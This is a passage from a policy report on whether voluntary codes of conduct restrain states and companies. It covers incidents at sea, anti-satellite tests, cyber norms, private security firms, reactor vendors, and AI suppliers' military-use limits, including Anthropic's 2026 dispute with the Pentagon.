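Even perfect export rules would miss much of the problem because they apply only to sales abroad. A nuclear-armed state needs no export licence to write software for its own warning system or buy it from a domestic company. The supplier groups also let their most powerful members keep their own weapons while asking them to withhold weapons technology from others, which is easier than self-restraint. To copy what works in export control, a government would need a domestic office with the legal power to refuse software before it enters the nuclear command system.

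## Have codes for behaviour at sea, in space and in cyberspace prevented dangerous acts?

Voluntary rules limit what armed forces and intelligence services do to one another at sea, in orbit and in computer networks. These rules have been most useful in preventing accidents, and have done little to stop governments from creating danger on purpose.

### When two warships meet

In 2013 a Chinese navy ship nearly collided with an American missile cruiser. The following April, naval chiefs from more than 20 countries, including China, the United States, Japan and Russia, met in Qingdao and approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, according to Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014). The code is not legally binding.

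Under the code, if a Chinese frigate and an American destroyer meet by chance, each crew should radio the other to identify its ship and say what it is about to do, using a short list of standard signals so that they don't need an interpreter. Both ships should keep a safe speed and distance and stay clear of any formation the other belongs to. Zhou (2014), in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*, adds that crews should not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at the other ship. A fire-control radar guides a weapon to its target, so the other crew can't tell a drill from the start of an attack.

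Crews can learn these rules quickly. The U.S. 7th Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, reported in *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training* (2014) that its ships and aircraft were already training in the code two weeks after the vote.

But the code applies only to naval ships and aircraft. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement. Researchers at CSIS counted 45 clashes and stand-offs in the South China Sea between 2010 and 2016, and Chinese coastguard ships took part in about two-thirds of them. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer, the only ship involved that came under the code, collided with a Chinese coastguard ship near Scarborough Shoal while both were chasing a Philippine coastguard vessel.

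### The American-Soviet agreement of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union had dealt with the same problem in a binding agreement. In the 1960s their warships followed and crowded each other on the high seas, and sometimes collided. Naval staffs negotiated the rules in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion and a lack of political attention. Both governments signed in May 1972.

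The agreement's rules of conduct are much like those of the 2014 code and include the same ban on simulated attacks. It also requires three to five days' notice of activities on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on reports of incidents. Officers from the two navies meet every year to review them, so an admiral whose captain behaves recklessly has to explain it to someone he will meet again.

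Serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s, according to US Navy figures that historians often quote. Relations had warmed by 1972, which could explain an early drop, but the number was still low in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again and the Soviet navy was larger and sailed further from home. This is some of the best evidence that agreed rules can make rival forces safer, although the count comes from only one of the two navies.

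The 1972 agreement did not stop deliberate collisions where the American and Soviet governments disputed the rules. In February 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, as they passed through Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement covers the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about when foreign warships may pass through coastal waters. They settled the question in a joint statement the next year.

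The 1972 agreement has not stopped intimidation from the air either. In April 2014 a Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the American destroyer *Donald Cook*. The Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs' *The Limits of Pacific Maritime Law* sarcastically cites the incident as proof that the agreement is "ironclad".

No comparable public series exists for the 2014 code. US military statistics that CNN obtained in 2018 showed 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces since 2016, but no matching figure is available for the years before the code. The data on aircraft are clearer and show a worsening trend. The Pentagon reported in 2023 that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. By then China and the United States had accepted the code and agreed on non-binding bilateral rules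 for ships and aircraft.

American officials said that the intercepts became less frequent after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The rules had not changed, so the most likely cause is a decision in Beijing. China objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, and better signals cannot remove a pilot's reason to look dangerous if he has orders to discourage those flights.

The yearly meetings may have mattered more than the legal form of the 1972 agreement. The American and Soviet navies continued them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. China and the United States have held similar talks under a 1998 agreement. China cancelled them in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

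### The South China Sea

In 2002 China and the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. They promised to settle their disputes without force and to exercise self-restraint, for example by not putting people on uninhabited islands and reefs.

China took control of Scarborough Shoal after a stand-off with the Philippines in 2012. From 2013 it turned seven reefs into artificial islands, several of them with military runways. It already had outposts on those reefs, so it could say it had not occupied any uninhabited ones. The declaration's wording restrained the spread of outposts but was too vague to stop a government from turning an outpost into a base. In 2015 an international tribunal found that the declaration was a political agreement not meant to be legally binding, so it could not keep the Philippines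 from taking China to arbitration. The tribunal rejected most of China's claims the next year, and China refused to accept the ruling.

A fuller code has taken much longer. China and ASEAN began negotiating it in 2005 and agreed in 2023 to finish by 2026, according to *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). They missed the deadline. By November 2026 they had provisionally agreed on about 80% of the paragraphs, but not on which waters the code would cover, how to define sensitive terms or whether it would be legally binding. These unresolved points largely determine what the code would restrain, so the 80% figure makes the talks look closer to success than they are.

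Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*, reports one step forward: the new code would build on the 2002 declaration. The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, thought the rest might take another five or six months. Singapore will take over the talks when it becomes ASEAN chair in 2027. Aries Arugay, a researcher at a Singapore institute, warned that a weak code could constrain the Philippines without meaningfully restricting China.

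The South China Sea also matters for nuclear stability, because China bases submarines with nuclear missiles on Hainan island, at the sea's northern edge. American ships and aircraft search for these submarines. Neither the 1972 agreement nor the 2014 code limits such searches or regulates how submerged submarines follow one another. In 1993 an American submarine hit a Russian missile submarine in the Barents Sea, and in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Navies will not announce the positions of their missile submarines to prevent collisions, because these submarines survive by hiding.

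### Why the European space code failed

The European Union proposed a code of conduct for space in 2007. It aimed to reduce the number of events that create debris and make space operations more open, so that satellites and debris do not collide (Farnsworth, *No End in Sight for Space Code*). Delegates from 109 countries met in New York in July 2015 for what the organisers had called the start of formal negotiations. According to the chairman's summary, they amended the programme at the start of the week and discussed the code "in a non-negotiating mode" (Marchisio 2015, *Multilateral Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities*).

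One reason was that the draft combined everyday safety with military restraint. The United States and many others wanted it to prohibit the deliberate creation of debris, including with anti-satellite weapons. China, Russia and some non-aligned countries wanted it to cover only peaceful uses of space. They also objected to a clause that reaffirmed the right of self-defence, which critics thought could indirectly permit weapons in space.

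Delegates also disagreed about who should write the code. The EU had drafted the text and then consulted other governments in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg. The leaders of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had already called for consensus-based talks within the UN "without specific deadlines", according to Arms Control Today's *EU Ready for Negotiations on Space Code*. The United States and EU members had resisted such talks because they feared getting stuck in procedure. In New York many delegates insisted on a UN mandate, and the EU gave way.

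The analyst Michael Krepon, who supported the code, wrote that it "got mugged" and named Russia and China as the ringleaders (*Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York*, Arms Control Wonk, 2015). In January 2016 a State Department official called the process "unsuccessful" (*Space Code Process Called 'Unsuccessful'*, Arms Control Today, 2016).

The Hague Code had gone ahead despite similar disputes because its final text was issued for willing states to accept. The EU could have issued its space code in the same way, but without Russia and China, the code would have left out two of the three countries that had destroyed satellites by then.

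### The pledge against anti-satellite tests

The next attempt was much narrower. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to hit a satellite. Canada made the same pledge in May. By October 2023 Norway and Costa Rica had joined, bringing the total to 37 states, according to *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023), a study by the Secure World Foundation, an American space security organisation. Three years later *Golden Dome*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still put the number at about three dozen, so the pledge seems to have stopped spreading.

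On 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to refrain from destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) tests. Russia and China voted against, as did Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India and Pakistan were among those that abstained (*U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* gives the full list). More than four times as many states voted for the resolution as had pledged by October 2023 not to conduct such tests.

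Only the United States, Russia, China and India have shown that they can destroy a satellite this way. Russia, China and India have not made the pledge, as the Secure World Foundation notes. Apart from the United States, most of the states that have made it could not destroy a satellite this way.

The latest known destructive anti-satellite test was Russia's, in November 2021. Five years without another are encouraging, but such tests were always rare. China destroyed a satellite in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021, a total of four tests in about 15 years. If tests happened at random at that rate, about a quarter of five-year periods would have none. The states that have not made the pledge may also have stopped testing for reasons of their own.

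### Why this act was easier to agree on

Destroying a satellite with a missile is an unusually easy act to define, because the government's intent doesn't matter. There is also little doubt about who fired the missile. Many proposed space rules fail because a satellite that can repair another one can also disable it, as the Lowy Institute points out.

The debris also endangers everybody. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces after Russia's 2021 test, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) lists 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian weapons tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* says destructive tests are getting more attention largely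 because of this shared threat.

Anti-satellite tests that create debris also have little military value. A satellite follows a predictable path, so it is easier to hit than a warhead surrounded by decoys. Engineers can prove most of what they need with missile defence tests and simulations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that the United States would almost certainly not have pledged to forgo these tests if it had doubted its ability to disrupt an enemy's satellites in wartime.

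This helps to explain Russian and Chinese opposition. The pledge requires the United States to give up little, and it does not cover the American plan to put missile interceptors in orbit, which worries Russia and China more. They want a treaty against weapons in space, which the United States calls unworkable. The Lowy Institute article concludes that each side offers binding rules only when they would require it to give up little that it values.

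The pledge covers only destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth. A government that has made it can still keep such missiles, fire one past a satellite, or use one in war. It can also put other weapons in orbit. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had put weapons in orbit, but did not say what they do (Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026)).

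The next month China fired a projectile from a satellite to try to intercept a missile launched from Earth, according to *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, said that China had tried to mask the test with a surface-to-air launch. Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, reports that it is unclear whether the weapon worked or whether the missile was its target. The test would not have broken the pledge even if China had made it, because the weapon started in orbit and the reported target was a missile.

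The pledge has not become law in the United States either, and any administration can drop it. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed in Congress. In July 2026 American diplomats gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not among them. An earlier UN group on responsible behaviour ended without a consensus report, and SIPRI described progress in the UN's space security talks in 2025 as stalled.

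### What protects warning satellites?

Most satellites that watch for missile launches sit about 36,000 km above the Earth or spend most of each orbit at a similar height. The Federation of American Scientists says that nearly all existing missile defence interceptors cannot reach them at that height. The pledge therefore forbids tests of weapons that mostly could not hit these satellites. It does more to protect satellites in low orbit, where debris is a bigger danger and where the United States is adding new satellites to track missiles.

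Jamming, lasers, hacking and satellites that manoeuvre close to their targets are more realistic threats to warning satellites in high orbits. No code bans interfering with warning satellites. China, Russia and the United States probably all have spacecraft that can approach another satellite and interfere with it, according to Arms Control Today.

Treaties have given satellites some protection. Until it ended, New START barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check the other's compliance. A 1971 agreement still requires the two countries to tell each other immediately if they detect interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. No equivalent agreement covers China. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where one explosion could disable many satellites. In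 April 2024 Russia, which the United States had accused of developing such a weapon, vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the treaty.

Ground-based warning radars are no better protected. Ukrainian drones reportedly damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and AI guidance could make such conventional strikes easier.

### Eleven norms for cyberspace

A cloud of debris is visible to anyone with a good radar, whereas a hacked computer may look normal for months. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel and Pakistan, nevertheless agreed on voluntary norms for what governments do in computer networks. Under the eleven norms, states should:

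- cooperate to make information technology more secure and stable
- consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the culprit
- not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations
- help one another act against criminals and terrorists online
- respect human rights online, including privacy
- not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of their obligations under international law
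- protect their own critical infrastructure
- respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure
- keep supply chains secure and curb the spread of malicious tools
- report software vulnerabilities responsibly and share remedies
- not attack the emergency teams that other states use to deal with cyber incidents, or use their own teams for attacks.

On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all its members to follow these norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service with the attack.

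The American and British governments say that service was also responsible for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world in June 2017. An American official put the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. It also cut the remote link to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denies carrying out such attacks. All UN members, including Russia, had endorsed the norms again in 2021.

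Other countries have faced similar accusations. Iran blamed Israel and the United States for a cyberattack that shut down petrol stations across the country in 2021. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had broken into networks that run power, water and transport in the United States so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, China may not have broken the norm on critical infrastructure, which forbids damaging a system but does not mention gaining access to it. The norm's words "in breach of international law" are also open to dispute, because governments disagree about what that law forbids in cyberspace.

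The norms have not stopped governments that had a strong military reason to attack. They may have discouraged other attacks, but nobody can measure how many.

There is better evidence about a narrower promise, made in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets online to help their companies. FireEye, a security company, found that China-based groups broke into about 60 networks a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten a month by spring 2016. However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Public accusations, American criminal charges against Chinese officers and the threat of sanctions may explain the fall just as well. American officials later said that China had resumed stealing secrets.

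### Who did it?

A victim usually has to trace an attack through several hacked computers, often in countries that had nothing to do with it. Investigators compare the attacker's code, working hours and servers with those of earlier attacks, but a careful attacker can copy all of these. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged one of them. The United States later charged Russian officers over the attack.

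Governments often identify the culprit eventually. The United States and Britain took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, and the United States brought charges over the first Ukrainian blackout almost five years after it happened. Much of the best evidence comes from spying, so governments keep it secret, and other states have to decide whether to trust the accuser.

A promise that rests on the fear of getting caught therefore works only if the victim of a blackout can show convincingly who caused it. Forged evidence can lead the victim to punish a state that kept its word.

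In July 2025 UN members agreed by consensus to set up a permanent forum on the subject, the Global Mechanism, to replace a series of temporary groups. The plan provides for a full meeting every year, two groups on particular topics and a review conference every five years. By then, more than 100 governments had joined a directory of contacts to use during an incident. The forum can keep governments talking, as the Hague Code's meetings do, but it has no power to investigate an attack or decide who carried it out.

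### Nuclear command networks

The eleven norms do not mention nuclear command systems. The norm on critical infrastructure refers to services for the public and lets each state decide which of its systems are critical, so it is doubtful whether it applies to a secret military network. It also does not cover espionage. A state that finds an intruder in its warning network cannot easily tell whether the intruder intends to read data or to disable the system during an attack, and it may have to make that judgment in a crisis.

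A binding American-Soviet agreement of 1989 covers peacetime interference with the other side's command and control networks if it could injure people or damage equipment. Its negotiators had in mind forces operating close to each other, and an intrusion that only copies or alters data might fall outside it. In 2013 the American and Russian governments also agreed to send messages about cyber incidents through the centres that exchange their missile launch notices. The Obama administration reportedly used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election.

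A rule against attacking nuclear command systems is still only a proposal, and governments rely more on threats. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said that an attack on its warning or command systems could lead to a nuclear response. Russia's doctrine contains a similar warning about attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. Such threats may deter a deliberate attack, but they make a mistaken accusation much more dangerous.

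## Can codes of conduct bind companies?

A company that breaks its own code of conduct usually breaks no law, and it can rewrite the code whenever it likes. But its customers can make the code a condition of doing business. Governments did this with private security companies after a massacre in Baghdad. In 2026 the Pentagon used the same buying power to press an AI company to drop its limits on military use, and stopped buying from the company when it refused.

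### Armed guards after Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square and killed 17 Iraqis. An American jury convicted four of them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. According to *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*, incidents like this drew attention to how hard it was to hold international security companies to account.

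Switzerland and the Red Cross had already begun talks with governments about private security companies. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, agreed on the Montreux Document. It sets out what existing law requires of the state that hires a security company, the state where the guards work and the state where the company is based. It also lists about 70 good practices, such as checking a company's record and training before hiring it. The document creates no new legal obligations.

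The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, a code for the companies themselves, followed in November 2010. It allows guards to use firearms against people only in self-defence, to protect others from death or serious injury, or to stop a crime that gravely threatens life. Companies must also vet and train their guards, report incidents and handle complaints. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013. Signing was free at the time, and nobody monitored the companies afterwards.

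The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which oversees the code, started work in late 2013, according to IHRB's *The Private Security Industry and Human Rights*. Companies, governments and civil society groups run it together. Fewer than 150 companies joined at the start, which suggests that many of the 700 wanted the label more than the scrutiny, though some may have merged or closed.

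To get certified, a company first needs an accredited outside auditor to confirm that it meets a recognised industry standard. ICoCA then examines the company's policies and procedures and requires regular self-assessments. According to ICoCA's *Monitoring*, its staff also visit companies' operations, on a planned schedule and in response to complaints. Few codes that governments have written for themselves have a check as strong as these visits.

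Governments gave companies a reason to accept this. In 2013 the State Department said it expected to require membership from companies bidding for its next worldwide contract to guard American diplomats. The Pentagon instead required its contractors to meet an American technical standard that drew on the code. Switzerland went furthest. Since 2015, Swiss law has required Swiss companies that provide security abroad to adhere to the code.

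It is much less clear whether guards now behave better. *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct* summarises a study for the Montreux Document's fifth anniversary, which found that national licensing systems often lacked resources and applied low standards. Many states also monitored companies poorly. There is no public count of shootings by guards like the US Navy's count of incidents at sea. Even a clear fall in shootings would be hard to interpret, because the United States withdrew its forces from Iraq in 2011 and from Afghanistan in 2021, and far fewer armed contractors worked there afterwards.

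The code also depends on customers wanting restraint. The Russian group Wagner, which fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, never joined the association, and neither Mali's government nor Russia's required it to join. UN investigators concluded that Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the Malian village of Moura in March 2022. The foreign fighters were widely identified as Wagner's.

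### The reactor vendors' principles

Companies that sell nuclear reactors wrote a code with less outside pressure. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, began bringing them together in 2008, and the companies announced their Principles of Conduct in September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident. Those that adopted the principles included Areva of France, the American company Westinghouse, GE Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, South Korea's KEPCO and Canada's Candu Energy. Russia's state-owned exporter took part in the discussions, but neither it nor China's reactor builders were among the companies at the launch.

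The principles cover safety, security, the environment, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and ethics. Before it signs a contract, a vendor should judge whether the customer's country has, or will have in time, a competent regulator, a law on liability for accidents and an agreement for IAEA inspections. If the country has no nuclear regulator, the vendor is supposed to find out how the country plans to set one up before agreeing to supply the fuel. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to discuss how they were applying the principles.

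There seems to be no public record of a vendor refusing a sale because of these principles. They also repeat much of what the Nuclear Suppliers Group and national licensing offices already required, so a vendor could usually follow them without giving anything up. An early test of the ethics principle came in 2012 and 2013, when South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts in reactors run by a KEPCO subsidiary. The principles mainly cover exports, and these plants were domestic, but the case shows that a company's signature is weak evidence of how its subsidiaries and suppliers behave.

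Since 2011, Russia has been the leading exporter of reactors, with projects in Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh. A code that Western and Asian vendors follow does not prevent a customer from buying a reactor from another vendor.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In June 2018 Google made the best-known promise by an AI company about weapons. Earlier that year, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google responded with principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in other areas.

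The promise cost Google some business. It did not renew its Maven contract, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The Pentagon found other suppliers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Maven among the AI systems that the American military has deployed.

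Google deleted both limits in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together, including on national security. The promise had lasted less than seven years, and Google was able to withdraw it rather than break it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

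Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept its limits on military use and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The American military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its internal AI platform and asked Anthropic to replace these restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses" (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, 2026).

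Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the phrase. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk", a label from laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage and tampering. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

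Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said the government was punishing the company for its opinions. The Pentagon replied that a supplier's restrictions could endanger military operations. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect "a private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on its product.

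Part of the argument was about nuclear attack. The Washington Post reported in February that a Pentagon official had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help stop a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei said the Pentagon could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to missile defence uses. Whichever account is right, a military planner cannot accept a system that might need the supplier's permission during a missile's half-hour flight. A supplier that wants limits in this field therefore has to settle them in advance.

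The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Lin also blocked an order from Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

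On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it doing work the military considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

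Henderson's point matters for any company with a code, because a supplier is safer publishing no limits if openly stated limits count as a security risk. The question is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

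By September, with the court cases unfinished, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. This is unusually strong evidence that a company will keep a promise when it would gain by breaking it, though Anthropic may also have valued its reputation with staff and other customers. The case also suggests that even if a company keeps its promise, the military can still use AI in the ways the company objected to, as long as another company will supply it.

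### What the other suppliers allow

Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract allows the AI to be used for all lawful purposes. OpenAI says the contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but the published wording bars the AI from independently controlling such weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limit. Even if that is right, the clause requires the Pentagon to do little more than follow its own policy.

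xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems that same month. In April Google reportedly agreed to any lawful government purpose. Its contract is said to state that the military should not use its AI for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Records that the Intercept sued to obtain show close ties between the military and all four companies, including Anthropic, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

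These companies' public rules on nuclear weapons are mostly meant to stop customers from building them. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit developing nuclear weapons with its services, and Anthropic and xAI have similar bans. But in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to provide models to American nuclear weapons laboratories for work that included reducing the risk of nuclear war, with its own security-cleared researchers reviewing the uses. The public terms appear to contain no rules on nuclear command. A model that summarised radar data for a commander or drafted a list of strike options would not be an autonomous weapon, and would probably have been allowed even under the two limits Anthropic fought for.

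Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models come closest to a ban, prohibiting use in "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. The same month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an earlier Llama model. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but it could not take the model back. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT as a system that China has demonstrated for command uses.

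### The UN institute's framework for industry

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is trying to write common rules for these companies. It and the UN human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour at a government summit on military AI in February 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026). In October, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced a week of consultations with defence companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors.

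The framework is still in preparation. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes it as voluntary principles and practical guidelines that will also show governments how to buy responsibly. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and others have asked to remain anonymous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are not among those named. Contributing does not commit a company to follow the finished framework.

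The framework belongs to UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which opened on 17 June 2026 and is described in the institute's *A new home for AI governance* (2026). Geiss says that all of the P5 help to fund it, as ABC News reported in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Italy is another donor, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Italy among the donor countries of the new Centre of Excellence* (2026). The support of Russia, China and the United States for the same centre is encouraging, because disputes over who should write the rules helped to defeat the European space code. But funding the centre does not oblige a government to buy only from companies that follow the centre's guidelines.

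Companies may also weaken the rules while helping to write them. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines this risk in international talks on military AI and suggests how governments can reduce it while still using companies' expertise. UNIDIR has good reason to consult the people who build these systems, but anonymous contributors make it harder for outsiders to see whose interests the text reflects.

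### When the customer is a government

The buyer decided the outcome for both the private security code and the Anthropic dispute, though the results seem opposite. After Nisour Square, the State Department wanted guards who would not embarrass it, so it made the code a condition of its contracts. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted no limits except the law, and it wrote that into its contracts. Procurement can therefore make a code binding, but only for rules that the government is willing to impose on itself or that somebody else can impose on it.

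If a parliament forbade its defence ministry to buy AI for nuclear command unless the supplier had passed certain tests, officials could not remove the requirement by switching suppliers. Swiss security companies similarly cannot drop their code of conduct to please a customer. Such a law would cover only one country's forces, and it would have the least effect in countries where the legislature has little power over the military.

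Suppliers could also try to keep to the same limits, so that a government could not replace one with another. This would be difficult, because at least three companies were willing to supply the Pentagon on broader terms than Anthropic's. An armed force can also adapt a downloadable model or train its own. In Russia and China, state-owned companies supply much of the military's equipment and are unlikely to refuse their owner.

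A company's code is more likely to bind it when the code covers how a product is made. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) notes that developers make choices with legal consequences, such as how certain a system must be before it classifies something as a target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on images of forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also note that no binding standards govern how militaries design, test or deploy such systems. A supplier that promises to test for these failures and report them to its customer takes no decision away from the military. Commanders want to know when a system will fail, so they have less reason to remove this promise from a contract than to remove a ban on certain uses. The supplier may still be tempted to hide bad results if it fears losing the sale, so the buyer would need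 the right to run its own tests.

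## What have governments promised about AI and nuclear weapons?

The main promise nuclear-armed states have made about AI is that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Five of the nine (the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan) have accepted some version of it since 2022. None is a treaty, and some cover many more of the steps from sensor to launch order than others.

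### The promise of 2022

Britain, France and the United States made the first joint promise in July 2022, in a list of responsible practices they submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" makes this promise broad. An officer who checks a radar alarm informs the decision, while a submarine crew that fires a missile executes it. But the three governments did not list the actions they considered critical, so each can decide for itself whether the promise applies to software that ranks satellite alerts or drafts a list of targets.

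Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, point to another promise in the three governments' paper that matters for AI, although the promise does not mention AI. The governments promised to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". If faster software led a military to expect an answer from its president within two minutes, that would be hard to reconcile with this promise, even if the president still made the decision.

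The 2022 promise required little change at the time. None of the three governments had announced any plan to let a machine order a launch, and a month earlier Britain's defence AI strategy had promised human political control of its nuclear weapons. By the test Downs and colleagues propose, this is shallow cooperation. It could become deeper if AI improves so much that armed forces want to give it some of the tasks the promise reserves for humans.

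### The clause that the United States dropped

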